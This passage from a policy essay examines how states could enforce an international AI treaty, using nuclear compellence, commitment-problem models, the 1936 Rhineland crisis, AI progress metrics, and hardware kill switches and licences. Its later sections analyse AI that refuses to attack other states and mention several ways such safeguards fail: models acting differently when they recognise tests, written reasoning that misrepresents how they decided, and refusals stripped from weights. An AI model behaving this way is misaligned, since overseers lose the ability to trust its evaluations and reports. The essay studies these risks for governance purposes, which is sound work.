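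They attribute the result to the limits of nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb can destroy a city but cannot capture territory or free hostages, and any state that used one would face isolation and new enemies. The challenger's survival is rarely at stake, so the target doubts that the challenger would accept these consequences. Despite the American nuclear arsenal, Iran did not release the embassy hostages in 1979, and Iraq did not leave Kuwait in 1990.

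The main reply comes from Matthew Kroenig, Miriam Krieger and Hans Noel, who used the same data. Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014) sets out their case. They accept that the success rates since 1945 are about the same, but argue that nuclear weapons make states far more willing to issue threats.

| Threats since 1945 | Nuclear-armed challengers | Challengers without nuclear weapons |
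|---|---|---|
| Threats made | 49 | 69 |
| Successes | 10 (20%) | 16 (23%) |
| Frequency of threats | One in 1,000 opportunities | One in 16,000 |
| Frequency of successes | One in 5,000 opportunities | One in 69,000 |

Kroenig and his co-authors also found only three cases in which a state tried to compel an opponent with a larger nuclear arsenal. The one apparent success, by Turkey against Britain in 1963, may not have involved a threat. By their count, no nuclear-armed state had ever tried to compel a state with more warheads.

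The weapons may not have caused the difference in frequency, because nuclear powers also tend to have large conventional forces and interests all over the world, which would lead them to make more threats anyway. The reply still matters because success rates can mislead. If strong states take on harder cases, they may fail as often as weak ones while achieving much more. A post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, also expresses doubt that the success rate of threats is the right measure of nuclear weapons' value in bargaining.

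Neither side of this debate offers the remaining parties much reassurance. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, nuclear weapons would add little to a demand that the leading state give up its superintelligence. If their critics are right, the side with nuclear superiority has the advantage, and AI might give the leading state that superiority.

Most of the threats in these data had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, even when the challenger possessed them. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, looked for cases in which a state had both made a demand and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use a nuclear weapon. They found only ten such threats since 1945, of which three succeeded:

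- The United States demanded Japan's surrender in 1945, after it had destroyed Hiroshima.
- It demanded in 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba.
- The Soviet Union pressed China in 1969 to return to talks about their border, succeeding at the second attempt.

Downes and Glaser do not claim that the nuclear threat was the only reason for any of these successes, and they judge that both sides gained something in the Cuban crisis.

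In their account, a state is more likely to make a nuclear threat when it has a great deal at stake, cares more than its target does, has no adequate conventional option and has the nuclear advantage. Remaining parties that feared for their independence would have a great deal at stake and might have no conventional option. Their threats would be more believable than those of a government demanding the release of hostages. But the leading state might care just as much, and the remaining parties would probably lack the nuclear advantage.

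Downes and Glaser also distinguish threats that surprise the target from threats it could foresee. Japan did not know about the atomic bomb when it went to war. A leading state would know which of the others had nuclear weapons and would consider this before breaking the treaty. If it went ahead anyway, it would probably have already decided that it could withstand the threat. The others could change its mind only by showing during the crisis that they cared more than it had thought.

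The two Berlin crises are perhaps the closest precedents. In 1958 and again in 1961, the Soviet Union demanded that Western forces leave West Berlin, and backed the demand with nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had the smaller arsenal, and the forces stayed. The United States succeeded in the Cuban missile crisis, when it had many more warheads than the Soviet Union.

Nuclear weapons generally favour the side defending the status quo, which after a breach could be the leading state. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, discusses how a nuclear power can impose a fait accompli, as Russia did in Ukraine, because its victims fear that resistance will lead to nuclear war. A completed superintelligence would be a similar fait accompli. The leading state would not need to threaten anyone, because the other states would be the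 ones that had to attack.

A nuclear arsenal could still support enforcement indirectly. If China sabotaged an American data centre, its nuclear weapons would give the United States a reason to limit its response. Downes and Glaser mention a similar effect, in which a state that uses nuclear threats to deter its opponent from using nuclear weapons becomes more willing to use its own conventional forces. A threat of sabotage is therefore more credible from a state that could survive the retaliation. If AI eventually removed that state's second-strike capability, its threat of sabotage would become less credible too.

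### Remaining parties without nuclear weapons

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so most of the remaining parties would have none. America's allies could lose their protector if the United States broke the treaty. If China broke it, the United States could offer to protect them, but they could not be sure it would risk its own cities over an embargo that Japan or the Netherlands had joined. Pimpale writes in the longer post that it is extremely unclear whether Britain and France, despite being formal allies of the United States, would fight China if China attacked it.

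States without nuclear weapons can attack those that have them. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to destroy strategic bombers, even though Russia had long insisted that a conventional attack on such forces could bring a nuclear response. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats the raid as part of a wider failure of nuclear deterrence. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so it had less to lose than a country at peace, and the raid did not make Russia end the war. The raid suggests that a non-nuclear state might dare to sabotage a leading state's AI programme, and that the leading state might continue the programme anyway.

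Such countries could help nuclear-armed partners by sharing intelligence or letting them use bases. Some might decide to build nuclear weapons. That would take time and break their promises under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a small new arsenal would do more to protect its owner than to enforce the AI treaty.

Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear powers have rarely managed to coerce non-nuclear states into changing their behaviour, so a leading state could not expect a nuclear threat to make the Netherlands resume its sales of chipmaking machines. Their explanation was that nuclear weapons are too destructive to use in ordinary disputes. But a cyberattack that shut down one port for a week would be much easier to carry out, so the threat of one would be much easier to believe. If AI gave the leading state many weapons of that kind, it might coerce smaller countries more effectively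 than any nuclear power has.

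## When does collective enforcement stop working?

Sanctions, chip cut-offs, coalitions and threats of force all lose their effect as the leading state's advantage grows, but at different times. The enforcement window is the period in which the remaining parties can both detect a breach and impose losses on the leading state that exceed its gains from the breach. They may not act during that period, because acting early means accepting definite losses to prevent an outcome that might never occur. Political scientists have studied much the same choice as a cause of war.

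### The commitment problem

War destroys what both sides value, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) attributes some failures to settle to the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one party cannot bind itself to keep it once it has grown stronger. A rising state may sincerely offer generous terms today, but nothing will stop it from demanding better ones next year. Its rival knows this and may attack while it still can, even if neither government wants a war and each understands the other.

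In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had dominated the Gulf's oil, it would have had considerable leverage over the United States, which relied on that oil.

A simple version of the argument shows when the remaining parties should act. Let everything in dispute be worth 1 to them over the present and all future periods. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of benefit that arrives one period later, so the present period accounts for 1 − δ of the total and the future for δ. They have a chance *q*₁ of winning if they fight now and *q*₂ if they fight later, and fighting reduces their payoff by *c*. "Fighting" can stand for any action that would settle the dispute but also harm them, including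 a full embargo.

If they fight now, they can expect *q*₁ − *c*. If they wait, the most the leading state can give them in the present period is everything, worth 1 − δ. From the next period on, it will offer only enough to make fighting not worth their while, which is *q*₂ − *c*. If that number is negative, they get nothing, because they would rather have nothing than fight. They should therefore act now if

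*q*₁ − *c* > (1 − δ) + δ · max(0, *q*₂ − *c*).

The table uses a δ of 0.9.

| Chance now (*q*₁) | Chance later (*q*₂) | Cost (*c*) | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Act now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.505 | No, narrowly |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | No |

Enforcers fight if they expect to lose almost all their power and wait if they expect to lose only a little. In the bottom two rows, they expect to end up with as little power as in the top row, but they still don't fight. In one case they would probably win, but the cost of fighting is too high. In the other the cost is low, but they have already lost too much power. With the other values as in the top row, enforcers stop fighting when the cost reaches 0.6 or their present chance of winning falls to 0.3. An AI lead could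 raise the cost and lower the chance of winning at the same time.

(Fearon's printed condition has no floor at zero. Without one, the formula would wrongly favour an attack when the cost is 0.65, because it would let the leading state take more than everything there is.)

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when, within one period, power shifts by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. In one version of the model, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of what is in dispute. Patient states are then certain to fight if the declining side's chance of winning is about to drop by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). That threshold is 25 percentage points if fighting destroys a fifth of what is in dispute, and 100 points if it destroys half, in which case no drop is large enough to make war certain.

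This condition is much harder to meet than the one in the table, where a fall from 0.7 to anything below about 0.64 would justify acting. The two versions differ mainly in who makes the offers. The declining state makes them in Powell's, so it keeps whatever is gained by avoiding war, while the rising state makes them in Fearon's. After a breach, the leading state would probably set the terms, which makes waiting worse for everyone else.

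In both models, success is also permanent, but sabotage mostly delays a project. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay on deterrence describes, covert attacks slowed the American and Chinese projects but never halted either. If success lasted only three periods, it would be worth 0.27 to the enforcers instead of 1, and a 0.7 chance of it would be worth about 0.19, less than the cost of 0.2. They would need a lower-cost method or a plan for using the delay.

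Fearon adds that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year, the rising state would gain no leverage by growing, and nobody would need to fight this year. Automatic penalties are an attempt to make such a commitment, but governments can still suspend them, so they work less well the more hopeless the later fight looks.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the approach of superintelligence. It argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war, which comes more from commitment problems than from governments misjudging each other. The opposite failure, in which the enforcers could act but don't, deserves as much attention.

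### The Rhineland in 1936

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from stationing troops in the Rhineland, the part of its territory bordering France and Belgium. Germany accepted the ban again at Locarno in 1925, with Britain and Italy as guarantors. On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent in roughly 20,000 soldiers, of whom about 3,000 advanced towards the French border. Germany had been rearming openly for only a year, and the French army was much stronger. Nobody could dispute the breach, because Hitler announced it in a speech the same day.

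France manned its border defences and appealed to the League of Nations. Its generals, who counted police and labour-service men as soldiers, had estimated the German force at close to 300,000. They told ministers that a response could require general mobilisation. The caretaker government did not want to order this with a weak currency and an election weeks away. Britain saw little reason to fight over German troops on German soil. Italy, then under League sanctions for invading Ethiopia, was no help. On 19 March the League's council found Germany in breach of its treaties but imposed no penalty.

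In the model's terms, when Germany remilitarized the Rhineland in 1936, France had a good chance of winning a fight but thought it would require great sacrifices, and underestimated how fast its position would worsen. Belgium returned to neutrality before the end of the year, and over the following years Germany fortified its western border, which made it harder for France to help Czechoslovakia or Poland. Hitler had also offered 25-year non-aggression pacts when he sent in the troops, so governments that preferred to wait could tell themselves that the next agreement would hold.

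Historians disagree about whether a French advance would have made the Germans withdraw from the Rhineland in 1936. Hitler reportedly said later that it would have, but some German units had orders to resist. The episode is therefore weak evidence that enforcement would have succeeded, but better evidence that states may not try to enforce a treaty even when they have a clear breach, a legal finding and a stronger army. An AI breach would probably be less clear, and the enforcers might have less time to act than the three and a half years between the German move into the Rhineland and the outbreak of war.

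### The order in which the instruments expire

How long an enforcement instrument works depends on what the leading state must change to escape it. The state can improve its software in weeks but would need years to rebuild supply chains, and nuclear submarines may be able to stay hidden from it for even longer. The order below is a judgement, and the timings assume a fast project.

| Instrument | What ends its usefulness | Signs that outsiders could watch for | Probable timing |
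|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or strikes on the project | A finished model, with copies at many sites | Dispersed or underground data centres; chips moving from training to running models | First, perhaps within months of a breach |
| Chip cut-off | Enough installed chips to reach the goal, or a complete domestic supply chain | Stockpiles of memory and spare parts; home-made lithography machines | Within a year or two |
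| Coalition | Members that rely on the leading state's AI, or that accept a private deal | Banks, hospitals and ministries adopting its models; exclusive bilateral agreements | Variable, possibly before the breach |
| Economic sanctions | An economy that can replace or outgrow its foreign trade | A share of world output nearing half; essential imports falling while output rises | Several years |
| Nuclear retaliation | The ability to find and intercept nearly every warhead | Large orders for interceptors; new undersea sensors; missile-defence tests | Last, probably after several years |

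The coalition's collapse is the hardest to predict, because its timing depends on which state leads. If the United States had the AI lead, many of the other parties would depend on it for defence and AI from the start, so a coalition against it might never form. If China had the lead, a coalition might last as long as sanctions did.

The instruments that can stop a project are near the top of the table. Those near the bottom can punish the leading state or protect the others from invasion, but they cannot undo a superintelligence. A government that counted the instruments that still worked could therefore conclude that enforcement was in fair shape after the remaining parties had lost the ability to stop a project. The promise not to build becomes unenforceable roughly when the first two instruments fail. The promise to share depends on the other instruments, which were never very effective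 at compelling compliance.

An enforcement measure can lose most of its value before it stops working entirely. Under the earlier assumptions about chips and efficiency, a complete cut-off delays a goal by about 0.63 months for every month of work that remains. If the goal is a year away, an immediate cut-off delays it by seven and a half months. If the remaining parties deliberate for six months first, the delay falls to less than four months, and if they deliberate for nine, it falls to less than two.

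Most of the signs in the table have innocent explanations. A country might buy spare parts because it fears an earthquake, and hospitals might adopt foreign software because it works well. Stockpiles are probably the most useful sign because they have to grow before the breach, when all the instruments still work. Inspectors would need several years of records on what each country normally buys to recognise an unusual stockpile.

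### Response time and the speed of AI progress

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures progress by task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. If that growth continued, horizons would increase by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) during an enforcement response that took *m* months.

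| Response | Time taken | Growth in task horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The accused state's explanation under MIRI's draft agreement | 5 days | 3% |
| Normal notice before suspending a treaty under the Vienna Convention | 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| An embargo that governments negotiate from scratch (assumed) | 12 months | 10-fold |
| First UN sanctions on North Korea after it announced its withdrawal | 45 months | Nearly 6,000-fold |

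A horizon of 27 hours would grow to 270 hours in twelve months, or nearly seven working weeks. The last row illustrates how badly a familiar diplomatic timetable fits this technology and is not a forecast.

The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, that margin means time horizons grow between eightfold and thirteenfold a year. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

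A tenfold lead in the length of tasks AI can complete does not give a state ten times the power. The tasks METR uses to measure this length mostly have answers that a computer can check, and AI does worse where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model that succeeds half the time may also need a person to find its failures, which matters especially if the task is running a missile defence.

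Equal multiples of an AI's time horizon also don't represent equal gains. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. It found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the pattern at longer lengths holds, a tenfold rise from today's horizons would represent more progress than the rise from 3 minutes to 30 did.

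Power also depends on the gap between states. Every state's horizons have been growing together, but after a breach only the leading state's would keep growing. That state would still have to turn its lead into weapons.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The window would shorten further if AI made AI research much faster. The leading companies published a lot of evidence on this in the autumn of 2026, some of it conflicting.

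In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents working unaided completed 46 per cent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, stresses that performance is uneven, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failing at three-quarters of the complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. OpenAI expects overall progress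 to lag behind its measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks and people still choose what to work on.

Google DeepMind was more cautious. Its October report, covered in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By late November, however, senior executive Koray Kavukcuoglu was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

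The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot see most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the increase.

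In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much researchers' effective labour must have grown if the pace of AI progress has doubled. Some progress comes from adding chips, so software would have to be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving software takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, effective labour must have grown by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easier ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. In the same simple model, ten times the labour with no additional chips would still make software improve about three times as fast (√10 ≈ 3.2), so a chip cut-off would slow an automated project without stopping it.

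Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from the OpenAI and Google data. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths forecast from METR's horizons are 33 times those that OpenAI's agents could manage in the company's own work, and 41 times those that Google's agents could manage in Google's. This is a good reason to distrust predictions of when superintelligence will arrive that are based on benchmark charts. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, since agents that fail at half their tasks could still save researchers a lot of time on the rest.

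The companies' findings may differ because the companies themselves differ, and Anthropic may be further along. If progress were twice as fast, a twelve-month response would allow as much progress as 24 months used to. Over METR's range of speed-ups, the equivalent is 16 to 36 months. These figures are not multipliers to apply to the growth in task horizons, because that growth already reflects any acceleration that went into the public models. The remaining parties could not wait for the disagreement to be resolved before deciding how fast they needed to be, and a year-long procedure looks too slow even on DeepMind's more cautious account.

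### Detecting a breach in time

A leading state could avoid provoking a response by moving in small steps. Powell describes a result of Fearon's about disputes over sources of power, such as strategic territory. The rising state can make a series of demands, each the most its rival will concede without fighting. As long as each concession shifts power only slightly, they never fight, and the rival may concede far more in total than it would have given up at once.

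AI progress suits this tactic because a project can advance in small steps, such as training a model a little more, connecting it to better tools and giving it a growing share of the research. There might never be a month when enforcers would clearly do better to act than to wait another month. A fixed limit on computation helps by giving them an agreed moment to act, even though the balance of power doesn't shift dramatically when a training run passes 10²⁴ operations.

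Secrecy makes collective enforcement harder, since a state need not release its best models or even admit that they exist. METR's work at Anthropic shows how much can stay hidden even under favourable conditions. Anthropic gave METR deep access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Foreign inspectors at a government project would face the same problems without the developer's goodwill.

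AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises four objections to relying on rivals to watch each other:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials.
- A breakthrough could come and go before anyone had confirmed it.
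- Many laboratories at many sites may contribute, which stretches intelligence services.
- Spying good enough to monitor a project is good enough to steal from it, and a discovered spy could cause a crisis.

The essay treats false alarms as seriously as missed breaches. Chinese stockpiling for a national cloud service might look to Washington like a superintelligence project. Each side might also strike early because it feared the other was about to.

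A treaty would solve part of this problem if it required every large group of chips to be at a declared site. An undeclared cluster would then be suspicious whatever it was doing, and enforcers would not have to judge how capable its models were. Better algorithms would still be a problem, because they could make a permitted cluster dangerous.

False alarms are a problem even for good inspectors. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 per cent chance of a breach in any year, and that monitoring catches 90 per cent of breaches but also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of innocent years. Only about 27 per cent of alarms would be real. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise that to 87 per cent, but if it took three months, task horizons would grow 1.8-fold in the meantime. Enforcers could match their response to the evidence by pausing chip deliveries, which is easy to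 reverse, after a first alarm and triggering the embargo after a second.

More intrusive inspection would shorten the wait, but governments resist it for reasons other than hiding violations. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have helped distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, but they would also have created opportunities to spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley expects AI to worsen this dilemma because better analysis lets inspectors detect more cheating but also infer more secrets from what they see.

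Daley also argues that a state expecting a lasting lead has no incentive to accept monitoring, while one that expects to fall behind may welcome it. Inspection rights are therefore easiest to agree on while nobody knows who will lead. A state that begins to limit inspectors' access may be protecting its secrets, or it may have come to expect a lasting lead.

### Capability limits as triggers

If chips are an imperfect guide, a treaty could set its limits on what AI systems can do. Companies are now discussing a similar approach. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with each step beyond a limit requiring proof of adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how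 well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better.

This has some appeal as a trigger for enforcement because it is a single number that inspectors could measure before a model's release, and it would reflect improvements in training methods that a limit on computation would miss. But Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error at tasks. A developer could keep a model's text prediction just within the limit and use reinforcement learning to add dangerous skills.

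Kaplan was writing about companies that might bend a rule. A government intent on breaking a treaty could go further and show inspectors a weaker model while keeping the real one elsewhere. Inspectors need access to a model to test its abilities, but they can count chips without that access. A capability limit therefore seems more useful alongside limits on computation than in place of them.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard it can be to tell whether a capability limit has been crossed. One of its thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires that capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI is plausibly the reason. In November 2026 the company stated that it might imminently meet this threshold. Based on METR's report, Cotra thought it already had. Such a disagreement could last months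 between hostile governments, since this one arose over a fairly precise rule at a company that was cooperating with its examiners.

The limit also has to be well below the level that the remaining parties fear, because AI keeps improving while they test and respond. Suppose they want to prevent AI that can do a year-long research task, or about 2,000 hours of work. If inspectors test every three months and a response takes six, a model could improve for nine months after it last passed a test. The length of the tasks it could do would grow nearly sixfold in that time, so the limit would have to be about 350 hours. That would forbid many useful systems, and governments would be under constant pressure to raise the limit. If the response took one month, the limit could be about 930 hours. Faster enforcement would let the parties allow more capable AI, which might persuade some governments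 to accept automatic penalties.

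## What could bind the leading state after enforcement has failed?

If the enforcement window closes before the leading state gives way, the other states will have only the arrangements they made beforehand. By then the leading state's government can reconsider anything it agreed to, so the other states can rely only on arrangements that would still hold if that government wanted to undo them.

Some arrangements keep the other states able to punish the leading state, for example by leaving its data centres within their reach. Others limit what it can do, for example by giving it AI that refuses to attack anyone. A third kind depends on what it wants. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it had a decisive advantage, and find two general obstacles. A penalty that looks large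 today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. The government's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office and because great power may change the people who hold it.

### Data centres within reach

Davidson's plan on Forethought's website would have middle powers trade chips for access to American AI. To hold the United States to the bargain, its allies would insist on kill switches for American data centres and destroy the data centres if the United States later withdrew access. A related idea is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

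Other states could check the location of a data centre fairly easily, since satellites can photograph the building and its power supply. They would also have some warning if the leading state began moving or burying its chips, but the warning would be useful only if they could still attack. Even a data centre that stayed where the treaty put it could become safe from attack if the leading state's missile and cyber defences improved. Few countries could threaten a data centre in orbit. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites in tests, so Britain or Japan would need a new weapon or another country's help.

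Patell and Guest suggest that the leading state could keep many of its chips in another country and use them over a network. If the leading state attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This arrangement could continue indefinitely because the leading state could still use its chips, whereas a deposit of money would restrain it only until the date the money was returned. The leading state might try to retake the chips by force, but the host could destroy them as soon as an attack on anyone began. The leading state would therefore have to strike the host and its intended victim at the same moment.

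The penalty depends on the share of the leading state's chips that are abroad. Suppose the state could not replace the lost chips, and better methods tripled every year what each remaining chip could achieve, as in the earlier estimates. It would regain its old effective compute in about seven and a half months if half its chips had been abroad, and in about 25 months if 90 per cent had been.

The leading state could also reduce that share by adding chips at home. If it began with half its chips abroad, doubled its total every year and kept all the new ones at home, only an eighth would be abroad after two years. A treaty would therefore have to specify the proportion that must stay abroad, and inspectors would have to count the chips at home as well as those in the host country.

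### Shared off-switches

The leading state's engineers can disconnect a kill switch on its own territory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design that would be harder to defeat. Each AI chip would need an operating licence and would carry a device that could check and restrict what the chip computed. Each bloc of states could disable much of the others' computing power by withholding licences. If the licences expired regularly, the leading state's chips would stop when their licences ran out, even if the state had disconnected them.

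The states would not expect to use this power often. It would be meant to let those that had fallen behind bargain for a slowdown or a share of the technology. The devices would accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large fraction of them, had signed the change, so no government could suddenly free itself from the rules. A state with its own chip industry could still leave gradually by making chips without the device, though the others would have time to react. They would have more time if the treaty spread the supply chain so that no state could make chips alone.

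The parties would also have to decide how many of them must agree before the chips are stopped. Suppose ten states other than the leading one hold keys, and after a breach the leading state has an even chance of bribing or frightening each of them into leaving the chips on. Suppose also that in an ordinary year each of the ten has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to stop the chips for a bad reason.

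| Keys needed to stop the chips | Chance that enough states would act after a breach | Chance of a needless shutdown in an ordinary year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 99.9% | 40% |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 1.2% |
| 6 of 10 | 38% | Less than 0.001% |

Requiring three keys works much better here than requiring a majority. However, the example overstates how well all three rules would work, because it assumes that the states decide independently. A threat that frightened one state would probably frighten several.

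Patell and Guest also consider removing the decision, so that evidence of a first strike would automatically lock or degrade the attacker's most important systems. They compare this to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint brought back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025, and the sanctions returned over Russian and Chinese objections. But Iran had no control over the Security Council's procedure, whereas the leading state would have physical access to the locks.

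The leading state might also find a flaw in the devices and secretly free its own chips. If changes to the rules needed its signature, it could block them and leave every other state under restrictions it had escaped. That would be worse for the others than having no shared control. A state with the best AI would be the most likely to find such a flaw, as the discovery of weaknesses in internet cryptography in 2026 suggests. Inspectors could look for signs of tampering, but only at sites they knew about.

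Some restrictions would come too late even if they worked perfectly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers modifying chips so that they are useful only for running AI models. That could make it harder for the leading state to train a successor, but the state could still run the superintelligence it already had.

The parties could also do all their most advanced AI work in one international project. The host country might then seize the site, much as Baruch feared that a country might seize an atomic plant. Giving every party its own working copy of the best model would be harder to reverse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* outlines how AI chips could allow this. Other states would run the model privately on their own hardware, without being able to extract it or remove its safeguards, and the leading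 state could not take it back. They could easily check that their copy worked, but not that the leading state had nothing better. If it secretly trained a better model, they would still have the previous one to defend themselves with.

Lagging states have good reason to prefer arrangements like these, which limit the gap in power, to a promise that protects their independence but leaves the gap in place. Suppose they let the leading state advance on condition that it build nothing known to threaten their nuclear deterrents. Its AI might later invent a threat nobody had foreseen, and by then they would be too weak to demand another promise. The leading state would much prefer to promise to respect their independence, because it could then keep its advantage.

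### AI that refuses to attack other states

That promise would be more reliable if the leading state's own AI upheld it. Delaney suggests the United States could write two rules into its model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI to behave. Under these rules, the AI must not help overthrow foreign governments, and it must block any attempt to create a new AI without this safeguard.

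*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) describes how an AI agent might apply a treaty. The agent would generally follow its government's instructions, but before accepting a goal or taking an action, it would identify and interpret any treaty provisions it might breach. If the text was unclear, it could consult the rulings of a tribunal set up for the purpose. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse to act if that chance exceeded an agreed limit. States could rely on each other's agents with fewer intrusive inspections.

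The agent's government could get round a refusal in several ways without changing the agent. AI models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so an agent might accept a strained reading of the treaty or assume unlikely facts that favoured its government. Officials could also feed it false reports of an enemy attack to convince it that it was acting in self-defence. Patell and Guest raise this problem for "active shields", weapons that would work only against an aggressor. They think a simpler rule, such as one that disables a missile over certain territory, would be harder to fool, because the missile would only have to detect its own location.

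Other states would need to verify that every AI system they knew about would refuse to attack them and that no other powerful systems existed. Neither is possible with today's methods. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and the reasoning they write out does not always match how they reached an answer. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also easily remove its refusals. Passing an inspection would therefore be weak evidence of how a model would behave a month later.

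An AI that always refused to attack could still make an attack possible. It might discover a better sensor or a cheaper rocket engine while doing ordinary research, and people or simpler machines could then use the discovery to hunt submarines. To prevent this, the treaty would have to forbid much useful science.

The safeguard could also be lost when an AI is replaced, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing the safeguard on intact, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations and about a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty. Delaney's second rule is meant to prevent this, but the AI would need to be able to enforce it against its own government.

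Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have to be unable to attack the middle powers even if it retrained the AI, switched it off, trained a stronger one, passed new laws or sent its army to destroy the data centres. To check this, other states would have to judge whether the AI would win a civil war against the people and machines that might try to remove it, since examining how developers had trained it would not be enough.

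An AI that passed this test would permanently hold much of the country's military and political power. Few governments would accept that, and those most worried about losing control of AI would have the most reason to refuse. A fault in the AI would also be dangerous, because nobody could correct it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments can create new risks. Such an AI could bind its government to carry out a threat as well as to keep the peace.

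Davidson expects any handover to be gradual, with no clear point after which people could no longer take back control. The other states would then not know when, or whether, the commitment had become binding. The longer they waited, the less influence they would have over the design.

A weaker safeguard could still cause delay. Patell and Guest propose public procedures for changing a model specification, and audits whenever somebody removes a guarantee. More officials and engineers would then have to cooperate to remove one, and one of those people might object or warn another country. But this protection would last only as long as the government needed them.

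### Promises and domestic law

Outsiders could learn almost nothing about a government's intentions from sacrifices it makes while it is still vulnerable, such as spending a large sum on a gesture of peace. A government that planned to dominate everyone later would make the same sacrifices, because it would want to avoid being attacked first even more than a peaceful government would. A public promise puts the government's reputation at stake, but Patell and Guest doubt that losing that reputation would outweigh the gains from domination.

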